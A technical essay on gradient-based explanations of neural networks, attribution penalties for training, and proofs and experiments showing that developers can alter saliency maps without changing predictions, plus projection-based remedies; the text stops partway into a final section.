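# Manipulable gradient explanations and what they imply for training with attribution penalties

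## Gradient explanations and the penalties built on them

A gradient-based explanation of a machine-learning model's decision gives each input feature a score computed from the derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the image, so these explanations are also called saliency maps. People want such explanations because neural networks are opaque. A network is a function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts until the function makes few errors on example data. Reading the weights does little to explain why the network returned "pneumonia" for one X-ray and "healthy" for the next.

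Since 2017 developers have also used the scores during training. A person marks the features that should not matter, and training adds a penalty whenever those features receive high scores, in the hope that the network will stop using them. The difficulty is that someone who controls a network's weights can change its scores almost at will while its predictions on real data stay the same, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows by proof and by experiment.

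### Computing the scores

Let $f(x)$ be the output to be explained, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the input. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns one raw score per class into probabilities that sum to one. Anders and colleagues note that explanation methods conventionally differentiate the raw score and leave out the softmax.

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes a little and everything else stays put. Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrated gradients, the proposal of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of anything to explain (for images, usually a black one). It averages the gradient along the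 straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The resulting scores add up exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. The plain gradient lacks it.

A linear model shows how the three differ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the capital from two investments after ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. An investor who puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second would have \$115,000. Because the model is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the integral in the formula above is, for each input, that input's coefficient.

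| Attribution | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.05 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 105,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (100,000, 0) | 0 | 10,000 |

(Ancona and colleagues print the second contribution as 1,000, but their total requires 10,000, so this is a slip.) The gradient ranks the second investment far ahead, which is the right answer for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. Gradient times input ranks the first ahead, which is the right answer for someone asking where the \$115,000 came from. The last row shows how much a baseline can matter. If the baseline portfolio already holds the first investment, that investment's attribution is zero.

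On a linear model, gradient times input and integrated gradients always agree if the baseline is zero. On neural networks, which are not linear, they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients returns 1, because the output rises along the first half of the path from 0 to 2. The plain gradient breaks one of the axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues set for any attribution method. This axiom requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score. They argued from axioms because they could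 think of no empirical test that would distinguish a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the data. Several combinations of axioms single out integrated gradients, which strengthens the case for it as the natural choice. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each of those derivations fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

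Two more methods will come up later. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced, starts from the output score, labels it "relevance", and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so that neuron $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

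with $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight from $i$ to $k$. The total stays constant from layer to layer. In practice people add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The rule looks unlike a derivative, but Ancona and colleagues proved that in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs this variant gives the same result as gradient times input, provided $\epsilon$ is negligible. Researchers working on transformer language models have since used the equivalence as a convenience, since the gradient version has no denominator to stabilise, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

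Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), applies to networks that process images through convolutional layers, whose internal outputs ("feature maps") keep the spatial layout of the picture. It differentiates the class score $y^c$ with respect to each feature map $A^k$, averages the derivatives over all positions to get one weight per map, and sums the maps with those weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

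where $Z$ is the number of positions. The ReLU discards regions that count against the class. The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and it marks regions where the other methods mark pixels.

### Right for the right reasons

Training data often contain spurious features, which predict the label in those data but should not decide it. In the standard medical example, systems for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays relied on the tags that identify the hospital. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) recounts this example, citing earlier studies by Zech and colleagues and by DeGrave and colleagues. A network that relies on the tags can score well on X-rays from the hospitals it trained on and badly elsewhere. More data from the same hospitals will not help, because the tag still predicts the label.

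Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed to tell the network which features to ignore. For each training example $n$ an annotator supplies a mask, a row of zeros and ones $A_{nd}$ in which a one marks feature $d$ as irrelevant for that example. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

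The first term is the task loss, the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability $\hat y_{nk}$ to the correct class. The second is the attribution penalty, which squares the gradient components that the mask marks at each training example. The third is weight decay, which pulls all the weights $\theta_i$ towards zero. With a mask of zeros the penalty disappears, and with a mask of ones it shrinks the whole gradient, a technique for improving generalisation that Drucker and LeCun published in 1992.

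Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients and leave relevant ones alone, since nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Because human annotations can be imprecise, they kept the marked features in the input and only discouraged the model from using them. They also saw it as an advantage that the developer doesn't have to decide what an altered feature, such as a changed hospital tag, should look like. Speed also mattered, because the penalty requires a new explanation of every annotated example on each pass through the data. LIME, another explanation method, perturbs an input many times and fits a simple model to the results. It took roughly 1.5 seconds to explain one image of a digit, while the gradient took roughly 45 microseconds.

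The penalty differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes, not the raw score that explanation software normally differentiates or the probability of the predicted class. Ross and colleagues report that the sum gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the predicted class, and that the two were otherwise comparable. The two also behave differently as the network's confidence changes. With two classes, where $p$ is the probability of the first and $s$ is the difference between the raw scores, the gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)\nabla s$, while the gradient of the sum $\log p + \log(1-p)$ is $(1-2p)\nabla s$. When the network is 99% sure of the first class, the first gradient has 1% of the magnitude of $\nabla s$ and the second has 98%. A penalty on the predicted class alone would therefore fade as the network grew confident, even if the raw scores still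 responded strongly to the hospital tag. The summed penalty remains strong when the network is confident but vanishes at $p = 0.5$.

Later authors kept the general form of the penalty but changed the score inside it. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write the penalty with the gradient of the model's output $f$, without the sum, and list successors that replace the gradient with LIME or other explanation methods. Their own version and that of Heo and colleagues add robustness requirements.

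### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on a small network with two hidden layers, using data they had built to be ambiguous. Each input in the first dataset was a 5 by 5 pixel image with four possible colours, and two rules separated the classes equally well. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the mask covered the corners, the network's gradients moved to the top row. This took around 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. Across a wide range of settings between these two outcomes, the network used a mixture of both rules.

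The evidence that the network switched rules is weaker than it looks. Ross and colleagues tracked the switch by counting where the large gradient components fell in 1,000 test images, but the penalty acts directly on those same gradients. Test accuracy could not show which rule the network used, because both rules work on the test images. Their learning curves are more independent evidence. When the penalty mask covered everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, while the unpenalised network needed almost 10,000, so the penalty clearly changed more than the gradients.

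The second data set, Decoy MNIST, gives a cleaner test. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on test images. Ross and colleagues pasted a grey patch of 4 by 4 pixels into a randomly chosen corner of each image. The patch's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$ in the training images and random in the test images. The network now reached 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the mask marking the patches and $\lambda_1$ at 1,000, test accuracy returned to the level of the original digits. Since the test patches carried no information, a network that still relied on them would have kept making mistakes, so the recovery here is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network used.

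A third dataset joined measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so a model could predict the label from the four flower features alone. Accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed those features from the test data. Training with the penalty almost eliminated this drop.

The usual method of choosing $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data fails if those data contain the same decoy, because a network that uses the decoy will then score best. Ross and colleagues advised raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms had about the same size. If $\lambda_1$ is much larger than that, the task loss has a negligible effect and the network guesses at random.

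They also tried a version without annotators. They trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients, trained a new network with that mask, and repeated. On the decoy digits, one round recovered the lost accuracy, but by the last round some of the networks had begun to rely on the patches again.

A year later, Ross (2018) concluded in his master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, that gradient regularisation "actually changes why our model makes predictions". That is a fair reading of the decoy digit results. The general argument for the method is conditional, as both the paper and the thesis state. If explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should constrain the behaviour.

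### What is displayed, what is predicted, what is relied on

The condition is hard to assess unless we distinguish three things that "what the model looks at" can mean. For a pneumonia classifier whose developer has masked the hospital tag, it can mean the displayed attribution, which is the score an explanation method assigns to the tag's pixels. It can also mean the predictions on ordinary data, which here are X-rays from the same hospitals, where tag and disease still go together. Finally, it can mean reliance, which is how much the output changes when the tag itself changes. We can test reliance by pasting another hospital's tag onto the same X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged, and checking whether the predicted probability of pneumonia moves.

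A network can predict well on ordinary data however much it relies on a spurious feature. If sick patients come disproportionately from one hospital, a network that uses the tags in the images can give the same answers as one that uses the lungs. Similarly, the network with 99.6% training accuracy on the decoy digits relied largely on the patches. A gradient heatmap can also miss this reliance, even when nobody has tampered with the model. Suppose the output depends on the tag's brightness $x$ as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. When the tag is fully visible, at $x = 2$, making it slightly brighter or dimmer doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and the heatmap stays dark over the tag. But erasing the tag, which sets $x = 0$, lowers the output from 1 to 0.

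Integrated gradients handles this particular case, but a better formula may not solve the general problem. Ancona and colleagues asked whether the scores of any group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. They proved that none of the methods they compared has this property for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. A single number per feature cannot represent interactions between features. For example, if several pixels of the tag are each enough to identify the hospital, setting one of them to zero leaves the output unchanged, even though setting all of them to zero changes it a great deal.

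Measuring reliance directly requires altering the image, and the altered image may be unlike any in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that this alone may shift the network's output. Replacing one real tag with another is a milder change than blacking out a corner, and decoy digits with random patches are milder still, because every test image has a patch of a familiar kind.

What an explanation shows can differ from what the model relies on, and this gap can also be abused. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this abuse in *Fairwashing* and defined it as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. They left the unfair model unchanged and used an algorithm to search for short lists of if-then rules that matched most of its decisions while looking much less discriminatory. A dishonest company could present one of those lists as the explanation.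 A follow-up by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations also generalize to people outside the group they were built for, which makes the practice harder to detect. Anders and colleagues applied the term to gradient explanations, using the example of a bank that decides loans mainly by the applicant's gender and alters its classifier until the explanations point only to financial features. In this narrower sense, fairwashing means making a model's explanations hide its use of objectionable features.

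The developer who masks the hospital tag wants the opposite of what that bank wants, but both train the model to give good predictions and low scores for certain features. Their motives are not part of the training objective, so any weights that give good predictions and low scores satisfy it, whether or not the tag still affects the output. If explanations can change while predictions do not, a penalty of zero does not show that the model has stopped using the tag.

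## Why predictions leave the gradient undetermined

Knowing a function's values at a set of points tells us its slope only in the directions in which those points spread out. For example, if all the points lie on a table top, their values show how the function changes across the table but not how it changes with height. Anders and colleagues base their proof on this fact. They assume that real data lie on a surface $S$ whose dimension $d$ is much smaller than the dimension $D$ of the input space (for a grey image, $D$ is the number of pixels). They also assume that training determines the model's output only on $S$, because all the training examples lie there.

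Tangent directions run along the surface, and off-manifold directions lead away from it. If the premises hold, nearly all directions are off-manifold, and a gradient explanation consists largely of components that the data do not determine. Anyone with access to the weights can then change those components without changing any prediction on real data.

### A loan model with a redundant column

The argument is easiest to follow when the surface is flat. In Anders and colleagues' example, the bank that lends mainly by gender uses a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The raw score is the sum before conversion, so its gradient is the list of weights, and gender makes up 90%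 of their total.

Now the bank adds a third feature, the tax each applicant pays. Under a flat rate of 40%, every applicant satisfies $0.4 \cdot \text{income} - \text{tax} = 0$. Adding a multiple of zero to the score changes nothing, so the bank adds this expression a thousand times over:

$$(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0) + 1000\,(0,\ 0.4,\ -1) = (0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000).$$

A man with a scaled income of 0.5 pays 0.2 in tax. The old weights give him a score of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and the new ones give him 0.9 + 200.05 − 200 = 0.95. A woman with the same income scores −0.85 under both. Both models therefore offer the man a loan with probability 0.72 and the woman with probability 0.30, so they discriminate to the same degree.

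Their explanations are very different. Anders and colleagues rescale each explanation so that its absolute values sum to one, which makes gender's share drop from 90% to 0.9/1401, or about 0.06%. The chart makes the model appear to rely on income and tax.

The raw gradient for gender is still 0.9. The bank hid it by inflating the other two weights, so an auditor who looked at the unscaled weights would find the gender weight unchanged, next to two very large weights that nearly cancel. A penalty on the squared raw gradient of gender would also be the same for the new model as for the old.

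The same recipe works for any number of redundant features. If the data lie on a flat $d$-dimensional surface, there are $D-d$ independent directions $\hat w^{(i)}$ perpendicular to it, and the model with weights

$$\tilde w = w + \sum_{i=1}^{D-d} \lambda_i \hat w^{(i)}$$

Changing the model's weights along the redundant directions by any amounts $\lambda_i$, and shifting its constant term to match, leaves its output the same on all the data. Gender kept its weight of 0.9 because the redundancy does not involve it.

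Gender takes only the values 1 and −1, so the applicants lie on two parallel lines. A logistic regression's raw score has the same slope everywhere, including between the lines. A more flexible model could be flat in gender at both values and still fall steeply in between.

### Curved surfaces and arbitrary targets

Images do not lie on a flat surface, and a neural network is not a weighted sum. The general argument needs two theorems.

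Theorem 1 concerns extensions. Let $S$ be a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in $\mathbb{R}^D$ that is closed as a set, and let $f$ be a smooth function defined only on $S$. At each point of $S$, choose coordinates whose first $d$ axes run along the surface and whose other axes lead away from it, and pick any smoothly varying values $v^{d+1}, \dots, v^D$ for the latter. Then there is a smooth function $F$ on the whole space that equals $f$ on $S$ and whose derivatives at every $x$ in $S$ are

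$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) & \text{if } i \le d, \\[2mm] v^{i}(x) & \text{if } i > d. \end{cases}$$

The proof builds $F$ in patches. Near a point $p$ of the surface one can choose coordinates $(s, t)$, where the $d$ numbers in $s$ give the position along the surface and the $D-d$ numbers in $t$ are all zero on it. In that patch, define

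$$F_p(s, t) = f(s) + v(s)\cdot t ,$$

where $v(s)$ lists the chosen values. On the surface $t = 0$, so $F_p = f$ there, and the derivative with respect to each entry of $t$ is the value chosen for it, as required. To join the patches, take a weighted average $F = \sum_p \psi_p F_p$ with smooth weights $\psi_p$ that add up to one on and around the surface. Differentiating the average produces an extra term from the changing weights, but on $S$ every patch has the same value $f$, so that term is $f$ times the derivative of a constant and disappears. Anders and colleagues suspect that the result is "entirely obvious to differential geometers", who rarely need it.

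Theorem 2 applies this to explanations. Take any model $f$ with bounded derivatives and any target heatmap $h$. There is another model $\tilde f$ that agrees with $f$ everywhere on $S$, and so has the same training, validation and test error, while its gradient satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\nabla_i \tilde f(x) - h_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S.$$

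The proof first rescales the gradient and the target so that all their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which doesn't change the features' relative importance. It then uses Theorem 1 to set the $D-d$ off-manifold components equal to the target's, so they contribute no error. Each of the $d$ tangent components contributes at most 1, and dividing by $D$ gives the bound. Anders and colleagues prove the same bound for gradient times input and for the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that coincides with it in ReLU networks, but not for integrated gradients.

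The tangent components, on the other hand, cannot move. Two models that agree on the surface must change at the same rate along it. If $P$ is the projection onto the tangent directions at $x$, the manipulated gradient is

$$\nabla \tilde f = P\,\nabla f + (1-P)\,h ,$$

the original gradient along the surface plus the target's components away from it.

### What the bound guarantees

For the heatmaps people draw in practice, a small $d/D$ is only a weak guarantee that the manipulated heatmap will look like the target. Suppose $d = 15$ and $D = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, so that the bound on the mean squared distance is 0.019. If 10% of the target's pixels have the value 0.3 and the rest are zero, its mean squared distance from a blank map is $0.1 \times 0.3^2 = 0.009$. A manipulated model whose heatmap was blank would therefore satisfy the theorem for this target.

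The rescaling step also has a problem. The proof works with components along and away from the surface, which generally mix many pixels. If the surface runs in the direction in which all 784 pixels brighten together, a gradient of 0.5 in every pixel has a component of $0.5 \times \sqrt{784} = 14$ along it. Reducing that component to 0.5, as the proof requires, shrinks every pixel's value to about 0.018, and at that scale any two such maps are close in mean squared error whether or not they look alike. The formula for $\nabla \tilde f$ is more informative than the bound. It implies that the target appears clearly if little of the original gradient lies along the surface, and otherwise appears mixed with a remnant of the original explanation.

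Theorem 2 also proves only that such a function exists. The function constructed in the proof is smooth, but the proof does not show that a network of a given size computes it, or that gradient descent would reach such a network from ordinary starting weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether someone who wants such a model can obtain one in practice.

### A heatmap in the shape of 42

To find manipulated networks, Anders and colleagues started from a trained network $f$ and fine-tuned a copy $\tilde f$ to minimise

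$$\sum_{x_i}\|f(x_i) - \tilde f(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_{x_i}\|h_{\tilde f}(x_i) - h\|^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ runs over the training images, $h_{\tilde f}$ is the copy's explanation and $\gamma = 4$. The first term keeps the outputs where they were. The second pulls every explanation towards the target $h$, a picture of the number 42. The target was the same for every image, so a successful manipulation would produce heatmaps with no connection to the picture they claim to explain.

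They ran this on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The first two used a small convolutional network and CIFAR10 used VGG16, a standard larger one. The manipulated heatmaps closely reproduced the 42 on test images as well as training images. Anders and colleagues measured the resemblance with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures, and obtained about 0.8. They give the typical cost as an output error of the order of 0.001 and an accuracy change of about 0.2 percentage points. Their detailed results, which cover four explanation methods, vary more:

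| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean squared error of output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.0065–0.0093 |

On CIFAR10 the manipulation lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the output error is several times the headline figure. These changes are small for a manipulation that makes the heatmap show 42 over a frog, but a strict comparison with the original network could detect them. Fine-tuning only approximates the exact agreement in the theorem.

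The experiments also cover integrated gradients, which Theorem 2 leaves out. In the examples shown, a single manipulated network produces the 42 under the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a reason to expect this. The early part of the straight path from a black image to a real one lies outside the region where data occur, and training does not constrain the gradients there. Averaging along the path therefore adds more undetermined gradients to the one at the image itself.

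### How thin the data surface is

Nobody knows $d$ for a real dataset, so researchers estimate it, for example from how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports estimates for seven image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet, all much smaller than the number of pixels. For MNIST, *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites a range of 7 to 13 and one method that reconstructed the digits well from 5 numbers.

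Estimates of intrinsic dimension vary widely, however. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on 6,742 images of the digit 1. Six give estimates between 7.9 and 13, one gives 15.4, and one gives 84.7. Even the highest estimate is only 11% of the 784 pixels, so the premise still holds for MNIST.

The premise that the data's dimension is much smaller than the number of pixels fails for small images of clothing. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates a dimension of about 40 for FashionMNIST images shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels, which is 28% of the available directions. Shrinking an image tends to reduce the number of pixels faster than the dimension of the data, so the premise should hold better at the original size and better still for large photographs.

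The claim that a finite dataset lies on a smooth surface means very little on its own. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points fits on some smooth two-dimensional surface with its distances almost exactly preserved, if the surface can be as complicated as necessary. The claim restricts the data only if it also limits how sharply the surface can bend and how closely it can approach itself.

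This helps the manipulator more than it hurts. Theorem 1 allows any amount of bending, and for a fixed list of training and test images the surface isn't needed at all, because isolated points leave the gradient free in all $D$ directions. The surface matters because the manipulated model must also agree with the original on images nobody has collected yet. Sharper bends may force the model to change more abruptly just off the surface, which a real network is less likely to be able to do.

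The manifold hypothesis is more doubtful for language models, which first turn each token (a word or word fragment) into a vector called its embedding. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, counted how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On a smooth surface without sharp bends, the logarithm of this count should rise linearly with the logarithm of the distance, with a slope equal to the surface's dimension. In GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B, they found tokens at which the slope changes significantly, and concluded that the embeddings do not form a manifold because the local dimension varies too much.

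Anders and colleagues' theorems therefore do not apply directly to text, though they named language as a direction for further work. Their reasoning may well hold even though the premise fails, because a language model only receives vectors from a finite list. The gradient at a token describes how the output changes over small steps away from that token's vector, and no training text contains the vectors those steps would reach.

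### What ordinary training leaves behind

If the data do not determine the off-manifold gradient, something else must. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) identifies what does in a case simple enough to prove. The network is $N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$, only the weight vectors $w_i$ are trained, and the data lie on a flat surface through the origin. Each training step changes $w_i$ by a linear combination of training inputs, so the change also lies on the surface, and the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the surface keeps its random initial value.

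The off-manifold gradient is then left-over noise, and there is a lot of it. With high probability its length is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{D-d}{2D}},$$

where $k$ is the number of neurons that are active at the input. If half the neurons are active and the surface is thin, this is about 0.5, and it doesn't shrink however long training runs. When the off-manifold directions greatly outnumber the neurons, Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small step along a single fixed line away from the surface can reverse the prediction for any data point.

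Weight decay changes this by multiplying the left-over part of each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, so after $T$ steps only the fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ remains. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, the left-over part falls to 37% after 40,000 steps. Smaller starting weights have a similar effect. When Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights moved the boundary between classes much farther from the data in off-manifold directions and hardly moved it along the surface. So the predictions alone don't determine the gradient, but the starting weights and smoothing (any constraint that keeps the function from bending sharply) determine the part that the data leave open. Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open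 problem.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) measures how much of a network's gradient lies along a curved data surface. To know the surface exactly, the paper uses digits drawn by a generative model that was trained on MNIST and produces each 1,024-pixel image from 10 numbers. The images lie on a 10-dimensional surface whose tangent directions can be computed. For an ordinary network with over 99% test accuracy, the fraction of the gradient's length along the surface averaged 0.31, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Squaring 0.31 gives roughly 10%, so about 90% of the gradient's squared length lies in directions that a manipulator can reset.

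The fraction starts at the random level, rises quickly early in training, and then declines as the network fits the labels more closely. Accuracy does not prevent the decline. Bordt and colleagues construct a classification problem on which an optimal network that nobody has tampered with makes no errors, yet its gradient lies along the surface for about half the inputs and perpendicular to it for the other half.

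Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to fool it, raised the fraction on the digits to 0.68. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why this and related techniques work. For tiny random noise, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the output's response that comes from the off-manifold part of the noise. Making a model insensitive to off-manifold noise is therefore the same as moving its gradient onto the manifold.

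A penalty on the whole gradient penalizes all directions equally, but the task loss opposes it only along the data manifold, where the model needs a slope to tell the classes apart. The off-manifold components therefore shrink first. The penalty of Ross and colleagues takes this form when the mask covers every feature. The same reasoning suggests that training can reduce a masked penalty for a while by removing noise that never affected predictions.

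### Projecting explanations onto the surface

As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose displaying $P\,\nabla f$, the gradient projected onto the tangent directions, because it is identical for all models that agree on the surface. For the bank, projecting removes the component along $(0, 0.4, -1)$, so the honest and the doctored model both yield $(0.9,\ 0.086,\ 0.034)$, and gender's share returns to 88%.

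The projection requires estimating the tangent directions from data. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues took each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat surface of 30 dimensions through them. This method fails on CIFAR10, where the nearest neighbours of a photograph are often pictures of something else rather than slight variations of it. For CIFAR10 they trained one autoencoder per class, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The derivatives of the reconstruction with respect to the code give the directions in which images can vary, and the strongest of these serve as the tangent directions. The calculation took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They expected it to be difficult and to need a lot of compute for larger images such as those in ImageNet.

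The results support both the remedy and the diagnosis. When Anders and colleagues projected the heatmaps of the manipulated networks, the maps closely resembled those of the original networks, so the manipulation had worked mainly through off-manifold components, as the theory predicts. They also attacked the remedy by training networks to show the 42 in their projected explanations. These explanations were far less similar to the target than the unprojected ones had been, even with the weight $\gamma$ raised from 4 to 9.

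Later work partly supports projection. In a user study by Bordt and colleagues, participants compared the tangent and perpendicular parts of an attribution 600 times. They judged the tangent part more structured in 580 cases and the perpendicular part in none. But an attribution that looks structured can still be wrong, since a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured and has no connection to the model. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat alignment with the surface as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

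It is debatable whether this condition is even necessary. Bordt and colleagues hold that a component with no relation to the data explains nothing, even if the model responds to it strongly. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand predictions on familiar data, but someone worried about a spurious feature may discard the evidence by ignoring such components.

Suppose a second bank ignores income and uses the weights $(0.9,\ 0,\ 0.25)$ on gender, income and tax. At a tax rate of 40%, it makes the same decisions as the first bank, because $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, and has the same projected explanation. If the government then lowers the rate to 30%, only the second bank's scores change. The projection can't show whether a model relies on income or on tax, because tax is always 40% of income in the data.

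The hospital tag can pose the same problem. If tag and disease always occur together in the training images, replacing only the tag moves the image off the surface, and the projection removes the part of the gradient that corresponds to this change. The harm depends on the correlation. If some sick patients come from the other hospital, the data contain images that differ in the tag but not in the disease, and the direction that changes only the tag again has a component tangent to the surface.

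### The freedom that softmax adds

Everything so far has assumed that the manipulated model must reproduce the raw scores. Users usually see only probabilities, which softmax computes from the differences between those scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The gradient of each raw score changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything. This requires no assumption about surfaces and holds exactly for every input, whether or not it lies on the data surface.

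A small example shows how easy this is. Let the raw score for "pneumonia" be $\text{lungs} + 2 \cdot \text{tag}$ and the score for "healthy" be 0. Subtracting $2 \cdot \text{tag}$ from both changes the pneumonia score to $\text{lungs}$, so its heatmap no longer highlights the tag. The score for "healthy" becomes $-2 \cdot \text{tag}$, so the difference between the scores is unchanged, and so is the model's reliance on the tag. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent directions doesn't prevent this, since the shift also changes the tangent components.

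An auditor can defend against this by differentiating a quantity that depends only on the probabilities, such as a log-probability or the difference between two raw scores. The penalty of Ross and colleagues already differentiates such a quantity, the sum of the log-probabilities, so a shift of this kind cannot lower it. Srinivas and Fleuret add that gradients of the loss can still differ greatly between models with nearly equal losses, so this defence removes only the ambiguity that comes from the softmax.

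Their observation also makes it puzzling that the gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful. They suggest that training gives the raw scores some information about which images are likely, as well as which class is correct, and that this information produces the visible structure in a heatmap. In their experiments on CIFAR100, strengthening the link between the scores and image likelihood made gradients more structured, and weakening it made them less so. If they are right, a convincing heatmap may reflect what the images look like more than how the network tells them apart.

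*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses the shift to manipulate Grad-CAM heatmaps. The altered network adds the same term to every raw score, and that term depends on the units in one corner of its last pooling layer. This radically changes heatmaps computed from the raw scores, but leaves the probabilities and heatmaps computed from them unchanged.

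## Changing a trained network's explanations in practice

Altering an input can change the explanation of that one input without changing its prediction. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) did this in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* by making inaudible changes to recordings given to a deepfake detector. Altering a network's weights, by contrast, can change its explanations for every input.

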